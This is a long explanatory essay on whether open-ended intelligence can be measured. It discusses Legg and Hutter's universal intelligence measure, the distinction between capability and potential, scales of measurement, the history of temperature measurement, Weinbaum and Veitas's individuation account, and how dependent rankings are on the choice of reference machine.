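# Whether open-ended intelligence can be measured

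## What it would mean to measure intelligence that keeps growing

Measuring intelligence usually means setting a person or a machine some tasks and scoring the results. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the modern form of this practice to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1905 assembled 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and compared each child's score with those of other children the same age. AI developers compare systems in a similar way using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

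A test score reflects what a child or program could do at the time. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that this misses much of what intelligence is. They count what a system could come to do as part of its intelligence, and they think this growth has no fixed end. Someone measuring this kind of intelligence may want to know which of two systems is ahead, by how much, or how far each could go. A method that answers the first question may be useless for the other two.

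### Performance, capability and potential

A four-year-old who cannot yet read, a pocket calculator and an untrained neural network would all score zero on a reading test. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers; before that, they and the program's output are more or less random.) That score is their performance, meaning what a system did on a given occasion or test.

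A system's capability is what it can do now under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do it, and its performance can fall short of that. A child who reads well at home might score zero on a reading test out of shyness. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and could produce answers only slowly. An ordinary intelligence test would have suited him badly, but nobody would have taken a low score as a sign of low intelligence. For machines, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is not obvious what trying means for a program, but the account explains why a failed test is weak evidence that a capability is missing.

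The four-year-old, the calculator and the network cannot read under any conditions, so their capability at reading is zero as well. They differ in potential, meaning what a system could come to do through learning, development or modification, how likely that is, and how long it would take. The child will probably read within a few years if somebody teaches her. The network could learn to handle text much sooner, given enough text and computing power, or never, if nobody trains it. The calculator will learn nothing, even though it easily beats the other two on an arithmetic test.

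A definition of potential ability has to include how likely a subject is to attain the ability and how quickly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, observe that the term usually refers to both, and they want to extend this usage from animals to machines. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability with the right education if speed did not matter. If it could, all general-purpose computers would have the same potential in this sense, and comparing them would be pointless.

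Measuring a system's potential requires a limit on how much the system can be modified. An engineer could make a calculator read by replacing nearly everything inside the case, but most people would say that she had built a new machine. Potential also depends on surroundings, such as a child's school or a neural network's training data. A claim about a system's potential is therefore a claim about what it could become with particular help over a particular period, and much disagreement comes from people assuming different help or different periods.

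There is also no sharp line between capability and potential. Hernández-Orallo remarks that every ability is a potential. A driver who needs ten minutes to get used to a hired car can surely drive it now, while someone who needs ten lessons cannot, but where to put the cutoff between them is a matter of choice.

### A definition by goals, and two claims that trouble it

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit a dog or a robot as well as a person. They collected psychologists' definitions and looked for what these had in common. In nearly all of them, an individual deals with an environment. The individual succeeds or profits, which implies some goal. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the environment contains things the individual could not have foreseen. Legg and Hutter settled on the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve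 goals in a wide range of environments." This goal-based definition mentions no particular skill, and they turned it into a formula that gives each agent a single number.

Intelligence is harder to measure if it includes potential, as in the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter recognise that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on whether we count the child's faster learning or only the adult's fewer mistakes. Most standard tests are static. They sample what people know and how they handle one-off problems, so a quick learner with little schooling will do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person improves. Such tests are expensive, and the tester can easily bias the result.

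Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows, because solving a hard problem at once may show only experience, and solving it eventually may take only trying every option. That seems right, but someone still has to decide how long to wait. An adult will beat a child at almost anything today, but after both have had twenty years of the same lessons, the child may do better. If potential counts, even the ranking of two minds can depend on the period over which they are compared.

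The other claim is that the growth of intelligence has no end. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise the goal-based definition for starting with an agent and its goals already in place, when forming an agent and finding its problems may be the more general kind of intelligence. They also distinguish properties from capacities. A key's weight is a property with a definite value. What the key can open is a capacity, which depends on the locks it is tried on, and no list of possible locks is complete. Weinbaum and Veitas think the usual view makes intelligence finite by treating it as a property like weight, while they treat it as an open-ended capacity.

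A quantity can be measured even if it has no upper limit, as length is. Intelligence would be harder to measure if its growth kept adding new kinds of skill, because a scale made for today's skills might not cover the new ones.

### Four kinds of scale

From 1932, a British scientific committee spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured. Its members ended in disagreement, largely over what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes can be made to the numbers without losing information.

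| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What it would allow one to say about intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Labels 1, 2 and 3 on three tubs | Any relabelling that keeps the tubs distinct | A and B are different kinds of system |
| Ordinal | The tubs in order of warmth, judged by hand | Any change that keeps the order | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | A leads B by as much as B leads C |
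| Ratio | Kelvin | Multiplying by a positive number | A has twice as much as B |

Water at 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5% hotter than water at 10, not twice as hot. That ratio comes from the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero and puts the two temperatures at about 293 and 283. Zero is a convention in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so ratios change when we convert between them, and the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Equal steps stay equal, since 10, 20 and 30 Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 Fahrenheit, each 18 degrees apart. A claim that something is speeding up compares the sizes of steps, so it requires at least an interval scale.

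Stevens reasoned that if a scale would serve its purpose just as well after someone squared or cubed all its values, it is not even an interval scale. He classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because human attributes mostly vary over a range that is small compared with their distance from zero. That reasoning is fair for people but much harder to defend for a comparison that runs from an untrained network to whatever its successors may become.

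### How temperature got its degrees

Measuring temperature took more than building an instrument for an existing quantity, and the philosopher Hasok Chang has made its history a standard case in the study of measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, which follow Chang's book of that name, quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that he could not learn what the degrees on thermometers meant, since each workman kept his own standard.

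Fixed points helped. If water always freezes at one temperature and boils at another, thermometer makers can agree to call these 0 and 100, but they still have to decide how to mark the temperatures in between. If they divide the tube into a hundred equal lengths, thermometers with different liquids disagree. When mercury stands at 50, alcohol stands at 44 and water at 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, they would have to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which is what the thermometer was meant to measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact to discover, because talk of equal intervals of temperature has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid.

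Investigators still tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate. In 1772 De Luc mixed ice-cold and boiling water in known amounts, calculated the temperature each mixture should have, and checked which liquid's reading came closest. At the halfway point, 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc was delighted with mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and John Dalton, whose theory of heat implied otherwise, rejected the result.

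In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault took a more modest approach, setting aside theories of heat and requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers did not. According to the NYU notes, when air thermometers read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340 degrees. This did not prove that air gives the true temperature. If thermometers of another type had also agreed with each other but disagreed with air thermometers, Regnault's test could not have chosen between the two types.

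Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. They then used the instruments to correct that sense, and used the better readings to improve the theory, which led to better instruments. This process produced equal intervals of temperature, which nobody could have established at the start, either by definition or by observing the mercury more closely.

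### From a score to what people care about

A good scale can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists check it by asking whether different tests of the supposed property agree and whether the scores predict what they should, as Binet's scores predicted how children did at school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Denny Borsboom sets the stricter condition that the attribute must exist and that differences in it must cause the differences in the scores.

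A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Some human intelligence tests reasonably include mental arithmetic, since it correlates with other abilities in people. But a calculator's perfect score on the same items tells us almost nothing about its intelligence. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns more generally that simple adaptations of cognitive science experiments will fail when researchers apply them directly to AI.

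Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, separates two steps that people often combine: inferring the thing tested from the score, and inferring what people care about from the thing tested. Neither step has to be very secure to support a ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But to conclude that she is 50% better, both links would have to be close to laws of nature. Occasionally they are. Someone who takes twice as long as a professional to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast. But running speed is also part of being good at football, and no one thinks that doubling a player's speed makes the player twice as good. Lewis argues that AI scores are like the footballer's speed in this respect.

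### The possible answers

One possible answer is that open-ended intelligence has no measure. Weinbaum and Veitas come near this view when they describe it as something nobody can speak of clearly. Lewis considers a plainer version, in which "AI capability" is a loose term for a collection of test results and no measure is truer than another. He stops short of accepting it, with good reason. If measures were only conventions, there would be nothing to get wrong, but someone who defined musicianship as the speed of playing notes would have got musicianship wrong.

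Intelligence may support only a ranking, which would be enough to say which system is ahead. Lewis thinks people can sometimes rank the gaps as well. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. But Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, calls intelligence a conglomerate of behavioural features and denies that it has a gold standard. If he is right, even a ranking depends on how abilities are weighted. A calculator is better than a child at sums but worse at most other things, so neither is ahead overall until somebody decides how much sums should count.

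A measure relative to a stated range of tasks gets around this by making the decision openly. "It completed 70 of these 100 tasks, with this help and in this time" is a valid measurement, and letting the system learn first gives a similar number for its potential. IQ is relative in another way, since it places a person within a group of other people, which is why Legg and Hutter thought it a poor model for machines whose abilities may differ enormously. A number based on a fixed range of tasks holds only for that range. A system that keeps growing will eventually move beyond it, and scores on the next range will be on a new scale.

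The most ambitious answer is that intelligence is a true quantity, with units that mean the same at every level, as kelvins do. The psychologist Joel Michell has long complained that his colleagues assume mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing this. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that psychologists test it indirectly whenever they check whether a statistical model that treats ability as a quantity fits people's answers. The requirement is stricter for open-ended intelligence, because the unit would also have to hold for skills that no system has yet. Temperature is an encouraging precedent, but Lewis points out two weaknesses in the comparison. Thermometer liquids all expand roughly in step, whereas measures of AI progress follow curves of quite different shapes. There is also little outside the tests to serve as fixed points, as the freezing and boiling points of water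 do for thermometers.

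## The philosophical argument that intelligence is a process and not a score

When we use any scale, we assume that there is already something to measure, such as a child or a program. Weinbaum and Veitas object to this assumption in the case of intelligence. They think that much of what should be called intelligence happens while the thing that will later be tested is still forming.

### What a goal-based definition takes for granted

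In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends actions back, aiming for high rewards. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that this description can be used only if there is already a boundary between agent and environment, an environment with its own settled way of behaving, an agent with some abilities, and a goal that makes some outcomes better than others.

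All of these develop over time. An animal's body and senses come from evolution and growth, and a person's ambitions form over years of dealing with other people. The definition applies only after they have formed, so it leaves out whatever intelligence was involved in forming them.

Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to avoid the question of where goals come from by giving the agent a universal goal that includes all the others, because whatever the agent does to advance some goals will set back others. They are right about an agent pursuing every goal at once. But their objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which puts the agent in one environment at a time, each with its own rewards, and adds up the results.

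Their objection about other agents is partly right. They say that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, since nobody can work out in advance how those agents will respond. But an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense is a rule for responding to everything the agent has done so far, and such a rule could include another program that learns. The definition does leave out two agents that start without settled goals and acquire them by dealing with each other.

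David Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience, but experience seems to require someone to have it. Immanuel Kant replied that the mind brings categories, such as space and time, to experience. Weinbaum and Veitas ask where the mind got these categories. They follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who started without assuming a subject or objects and asked how both could form together. This changes their question from what it means to be intelligent to what it means to become intelligent.

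### How separate things come to be

Weinbaum and Veitas use the term "individuation", which they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, for the process by which a distinct thing comes to be. Simondon thought of an individual as a fairly stable stage in a process that has not used up its potential for change. Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with two people having an argument. While it lasts, their relationship is unsettled, and one may come to see the other's point or the quarrel may turn violent. If they agree on something, they have built a shared understanding that nobody could have deduced from their starting positions, and that they will act on together later.

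The process also works in layers. In a crowd of people who speak many different languages, people will soon give up on conversations they cannot follow and spend more time with those who share their language. Clusters form, with more talk inside each one than between them. The members of a cluster then adjust to one another, perhaps by settling who cooks and who keeps watch. Eventually the cluster can act as a unit, for example by trading with its neighbours, which makes it an agent in a larger layer of clusters. Each person is likewise an assembly of organs, and each organ an assembly of cells. The upper layer also changes the lower one. If trade between clusters picks up, for example, people who speak two languages will be in demand.

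This layering is why Weinbaum and Veitas call the process open-ended. Once a layer has enough members that differ enough from each other, it can supply the parts for another layer above it. They see no limit in principle to how often this can happen, but further growth is not guaranteed, because a layer can also stall or fall apart.

They add that most individuals have fluid identities. An individual keeps most of its organisation from one moment to the next but slowly changes its parts, until it may have little in common with how it began. This makes improvement hard to measure. If a firm started out making paper and now makes telephones, there may be hardly any task it did at both dates that could show how much it has improved.

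### A tentative measure

Weinbaum and Veitas still try to attach a number to the process. They borrow from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed the idea of information integration as a possible explanation of consciousness. The open-ended intelligence at work in a population P at time t is, they suggest, some function F of two quantities:

Intₜ(P) = F(Iₜ(P), OCₜ(P))

I is integration, or how much the parts' states depend on one another. OC is operational complexity, or how varied the parts remain. F is unspecified, except that it should balance I and OC.

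Lamps make a simple example. If a lamp is on half the time, at random, it takes one yes-or-no question to find out its state, so its entropy (a measure of uncertainty) is 1 bit. Two unrelated lamps have 2 bits between them, but if they always match, one question settles both. Integration is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole set:

I(P) = ΣH(pᵢ) − H(P)

Varley (2024), in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, explains this quantity as the number of questions saved by knowing how the parts go together.

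The other ingredient Weinbaum and Veitas want is for each agent to keep some behaviour that can't be predicted from the behaviour of the others. With two lamps, a simple proxy for this is how uncertain someone remains about the state of one lamp after seeing the other.

| Two lamps | Integration (bits) | Uncertainty left in one lamp (bits) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Match nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
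| Always match | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication is one possible choice of F, but any balanced choice would give a low score when either ingredient is missing. Two lamps score zero if they are unrelated, because they do not form a system, or if they match perfectly, because the second adds nothing to the first.

*Consciousness and complexity* gives a medical reason for measuring both the synchrony and the variety of brain activity. During an unconscious seizure, activity is synchronised across much of the brain but varies little, so it would score highly on a measure of synchrony alone. A measure of variety alone could not distinguish one interacting brain from a collection of unrelated parts.

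Varley works through a subtler example with three lamps. The first two are unrelated, and the third is on exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Any two of these lamps look unrelated, yet together they determine the state of the third. The lamps' individual entropies add up to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the integration is 1 bit. Ranking by integration alone would put three matching lamps higher, at 2 bits, even though they can only be all on or all off, while Varley's lamps have four possible states.

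Weinbaum and Veitas's formula for operational complexity does not match their description of it. The formula measures how much information each group of up to half the units shares with the rest, averages this over groups of the same size, and adds up the averages. Unrelated units share no information and so score zero, although according to the paper's main text they have the highest operational complexity. For two lamps, the formula is identical to integration, so perfect copies get the top score. For three lamps, perfect copies and Varley's arrangement both score 1 bit.

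The formula is closely related to a measure of complexity by Tononi, Sporns and Edelman. Varley describes that measure as low when the parts are all independent or all synchronised, and high in between. So the formula might work better as the whole measure than as one of its two components. Even then, it penalises uniformity only in larger systems. For example, four matching lamps score 2 bits, while Varley's three lamps plus a copy of one of them score about 2.67.

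The number also has a time subscript, and Weinbaum and Veitas expect it to change as a system forms. They don't assume it will be highest in stable individuals. An expert with settled habits could therefore score below a beginner whose habits are still forming. That might be reasonable for a measure of how much someone is developing, but it would not show which of the two is more advanced.

### What the signals mean

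Weinbaum and Veitas concede that the goal-based approach has a simple and reliable measure. They write that it is "not entirely clear whether or not [individuation] can be generally quantified."

Their main worry is that the statistics depend only on how often signals occur together. That may be enough for neurons, but people respond to what a signal means, that is, the difference it makes to them. A patient's answers to the offer of a cup of tea and the offer of an operation may each carry one bit, though the operation matters far more to her. The statistics also don't measure who is affecting whom. Two lamps on the same timer match perfectly without influencing each other, but coordination in Weinbaum and Veitas's sense requires influence in both directions.

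An experimenter could control for the timer by switching one lamp by hand and watching the other. Meaning is harder to measure, because the difference a signal makes to an agent depends on what the agent needs or is trying to do. Anyone who wants to measure it has to bring back something like a goal, even if the agent has only just acquired it.

### Whether goal-based measures are wrong or only partial

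Weinbaum and Veitas show that goal-based definitions of intelligence are incomplete. They don't need to show more, because they present their account as a complement to the usual one. A driving test can be a good test of driving even though it doesn't record how someone learned to drive.

A defender of goal-based measures can also argue that they capture part of what critics say is missing, because finding good problems helps people achieve their goals. A scientist who picks fruitful questions will usually discover more than one who does not, so she would score higher on a long enough test. But the test would not measure where her final goals came from or whether she could acquire different ones, which is a serious omission if potential counts as part of intelligence. Two programs might score equally on every goal in the test even though only one of them could take up a new kind of goal.

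But the alternative to stating a goal in advance has a worse problem. Weinbaum and Veitas regard every individual as the solution to a problem that can be inferred only from that solution. It is hard to see how anything could fail on this view, since even a pebble would perfectly solve the problem of being that pebble. A test needs some way for an answer to be wrong, and a goal stated in advance provides one.

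They come close to accepting that a pebble is intelligent, since they attribute limited intelligence to stars, rivers and weather systems. They think natural evolution deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does. They reason that organisms are highly optimised solutions to the problems of living, so the process that produced them must be intelligent too. This does not follow, because a process can lack the qualities of its products, as when evolution produces fast runners but does not itself run. A better reason to call evolution intelligent is that it keeps producing new solutions, such as eyes and wings, to problems that did not exist before. A market does something similar on a small scale when buyers and sellers arrive at a common price that none of them set out to find, an example Weinbaum and Veitas use to explain how values arise.

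Calling these things intelligent partly changes the subject. Scientists often broaden the meaning of an everyday word, as physicists did with "work", and the broader meaning can be useful if the new cases behave like the old ones in ways that matter. Evolution and human inventors have something in common. But someone who asks which of two children or programs is more intelligent usually wants to know how well each would cope with a range of tasks. Evolution cannot be set a task, and a high score for it would not help answer that question.

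### Two attempts from 2026

Later work has tried to make the idea of open-ended intelligence more precise. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended intelligence cannot be reduced to optimisation within a fixed representation, or language for describing the world.

The argument starts with purposes, which determine what counts as data. For a program learning to tell cats from dogs, the furniture in the photographs is irrelevant. If more data never lowers the program's score and the score has an upper limit, performance must level off, however much computing power the program has. To improve further, it needs a new purpose. But if it can only combine a finite stock of old purposes using "and", "or" and "not", it will eventually run out of new ones, so the language it uses to express purposes has to grow too.

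Hegelich and colleagues base the possibility of this growth on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that has a listable set of axioms and includes enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A richer system can settle some of these, but it will have undecidable statements of its own. There is therefore always a next step, but Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that people may not see it as progress.

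Their main theorem is about how much information such a history contains. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given record. Suppose every new stage adds at least one bit that no program could have computed from the earlier stages. After two million stages, the record contains at least two million bits of information. Now suppose a closed machine with fixed rules produced the record, and one million bits are enough to describe the machine and its starting state. Those million bits, plus a small addition mainly to specify the number of stages, would then be enough to reproduce the whole record. This contradicts the two-million-bit minimum, so no such machine could have produced the record.

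The proof works, but it depends heavily on the assumption that incompressible information keeps arriving. A short program can list the theorems of a formal system forever, and some of those theorems will be new and useful to mathematicians even though the program never gets longer. Hegelich and colleagues would not count this as open-ended intelligence, because the program selects nothing. But if a process is open-ended when it keeps producing new and usable results, their theorem does not rule out a fixed machine running one.

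The theorem also applies only to closed systems. The paper lists new information from outside as one way around it, and any child or internet-connected program gets plenty of that. The paper focuses mainly on groups. Without outside input or records, a finite group of finite agents must eventually repeat itself, just as a single machine must. A shared memory of unlimited size lets the group avoid repetition, but by the same counting argument, a closed group with fixed rules and such a memory still could not keep adding incompressible information. The theorem therefore separates closed systems from open ones more clearly than it separates optimisation from some other kind of intelligence.

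The amount of information would not make a good score either, because a series of coin tosses adds an incompressible bit with every toss. Hegelich and colleagues require each stage to settle a question that the previous one could not. This requirement rules out mere noise, but it does not measure how much each answer is worth.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, look instead at the primitives a system builds its solutions from. These include small reusable operations such as comparing two things, retrieving a memory or checking an answer. A system can run these in sequence, repeat them or choose between them. The closure of its primitives is everything it could build this way. For example, zero and the rule "add one" generate all the natural numbers, so a small set of primitives can have an infinite closure.

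Momennejad and Raileanu recognise that even a kit full of useless parts can produce unlimited output, so they look for the smallest kit whose combinations cover the relevant range of tasks. Hox genes are a good example from biology. Nearly the same set controls the body plans of flies, mice and people, and much of the difference between these body plans comes from when and where the genes are active.

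This approach suggests measures that someone could compute. Momennejad and Raileanu propose a Primitive Reuse Index, which would record how often the same primitive appears across different families of tasks. Another test would check whether a system can handle longer chains of operations than those in its training. Both are still proposals, but there is some evidence that the primitives exist. Momennejad and Raileanu describe work by Lippl and colleagues, who extracted operations such as "find the nearest city" from the internal activity of a language model planning a route. When the researchers injected such an operation while the model was working on a different kind of problem, the model's response reliably showed that operation.

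Counting primitives is not straightforward, because Momennejad and Raileanu let a recurring combination become a new primitive, much as a programmer turns repeated code into a function. Long division could then be one primitive or a dozen, depending on the level of description. Researchers could agree on a level and on some families of tasks, then test which of two systems reuses more of what it knows. The result would be some evidence of how well each would handle the next family. But the researchers would have chosen the tasks in advance, as the goal-based definition requires, and the measure would again leave out how a system comes to have new problems.

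## A single number for general intelligence

The results of any test depend partly on who picked the tasks. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this by including every task that a computer could set. Their measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's results on all of them, giving simple tasks more weight than complicated ones.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

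Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, and π is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat an agent as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The rule could come from a program or from a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that produces the next observation and reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if she is right. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and may change her guess.

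E contains every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Without the cap, any two agents that kept receiving rewards forever would have infinite totals, and nobody could tell them apart by comparing those totals.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights must be uneven to have a finite sum, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

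Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone taking an intelligence test might be asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. A person who answers 58 has made no arithmetic mistake but has assumed a needlessly complicated rule, and an agent with that habit will usually score badly under Legg and Hutter's weighting.

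The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly. A program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation does better, and one whose records go two steps back does better still. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below both learning programs because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

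### What changes with the machine

A program that takes one line in one language may take a page in another, so K has no definite value until someone chooses a language. Legg and Hutter call this choice the reference machine, a universal Turing machine on which all the programs have to run.

Suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z. Their shortest programs take 1, 2 and 3 bits on one machine but 3, 2 and 1 bits on another. Agent A is good at X, and agent B is good at Y and Z.

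| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **A 0.525, B 0.4375** | **A 0.2625, B 0.7** |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525, a fifth more than B. On the second, A gets less than half of B's score, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

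Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity usually don't need to worry about the choice of machine, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes c bits, switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most c bits, which hardly matters for a very long string. In the universal intelligence formula, though, K is in the exponent, so c extra bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. In the example, no program's length changes by more than 2 bits and no weight by more than a factor of 4, but that is enough to reverse the ranking. A 100-bit translator would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

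Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

They worked with AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI and the intelligence measure use the same reference machine, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

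AIXI can score close to zero if the score is computed with a different reference machine. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other action. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

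Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can score badly when the measure stays fixed and only AIXI's own machine changes. The machine might give great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys some rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI will then obey the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because this environment looks normal to an agent that obeys, AIXI never finds out that breaking the rule would go unpunished. A bad choice of machine does less harm to a program that only predicts a sequence, since the program sees the next item whatever it guessed, and the number of extra mistakes is limited. An agent that avoids exploring may never get the evidence that would correct it. With a suitable machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. There is also a choice of machine on which any given program,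 even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest.

### How much the result proves

By the theorem, the ranking is not guaranteed to stay the same when the machine changes. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, someone can write an environment that leads to that situation and then rewards whichever agent they prefer. Even with every environment included, the ranking therefore depends on the environments' weights, which come from the machine.

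Leike and Hutter's version differs a little from the original measure because it discounts later rewards and allows a slightly wider class of environments. I don't think these differences matter much.

One could choose a reference machine on which the environment that punishes AIXI has a one-bit program. Legg and Hutter's formula would then give that environment a weight of one half, so AIXI would score at most 0.5, while an agent that avoided the bad first action would score at least 0.5.

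A more serious limit is that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural and do not show that rankings change much between machines that anyone would choose in good faith. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. It might not exclude rigged machines either. The one that makes AIXI obey its rule whenever AIXI expects a reward above 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

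A universal intelligence score therefore depends on the choice of machine, much as an ordinary test score depends on the choice of tasks. It can still be useful if the tester names the machine in advance and doesn't choose it to favour a particular system.

### Why nobody can compute the number

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a few extra lines would let it search for the first string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, and print that string. But the whole program might be only a hundred thousand bits long, which contradicts the claim that the string's shortest program is longer than a million bits.

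It is often easy to find a program that describes an environment but hard to show that no shorter one exists, because some shorter candidates run for a very long time and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. The formula also requires infinitely many environments and lets the agent act in each of them forever.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for every regularity. In practice, people check for many and accept that they may have missed one. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating universal intelligence similarly, by testing the agent in a random sample of environments.

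Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did this with BF, a tiny programming language, as the reference machine. Choosing a program's bits by coin toss makes short programs more likely, which gives roughly the right weights without calculating K. They ran most of their agents in 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 steps in each, the scores were in the order they expected. The random agent scored zero, several simple learning programs scored higher, and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation to AIXI, scored highest.

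With fewer steps, all the learning programs scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its place in the ranking while the others kept theirs. It seems to learn slowly but end up with the best model of its surroundings. So even with a fixed machine, the ranking depended on the length of the test.

### A test that can stop at any moment

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) described several problems with sampling environments from Legg and Hutter's distribution. By their rough estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. Many of these would be useless for a test because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. It is also hard to know in advance how difficult the tasks should be, or how much time to allow, if the subject might be an ape, a person or a very fast program.

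They replaced K with a computable quantity, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time. They kept only environments in which the agent can always still affect its rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random should average zero.

The test starts at complexity level 1 and allows one microsecond. After each environment, the level rises or falls by a fraction equal to half the average reward. A subject at level 10 who earns an average of 0.6 moves up to level 13, and if she then earns −0.4 she drops to 10.4. The time allowed grows by half after every environment. The early rounds are too short for a person to do anything, but the limit reaches one second after about 34 rounds, which together last only about two seconds. No environment appears twice, so subjects cannot succeed by remembering an earlier answer.

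The tester can stop at any moment and use the average reward so far as the score, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an anytime test. More time should give a better estimate. Lowering the level in proportion to the loss also discourages subjects from cheating by failing slightly on purpose to get back to easy tasks and collect high rewards there.

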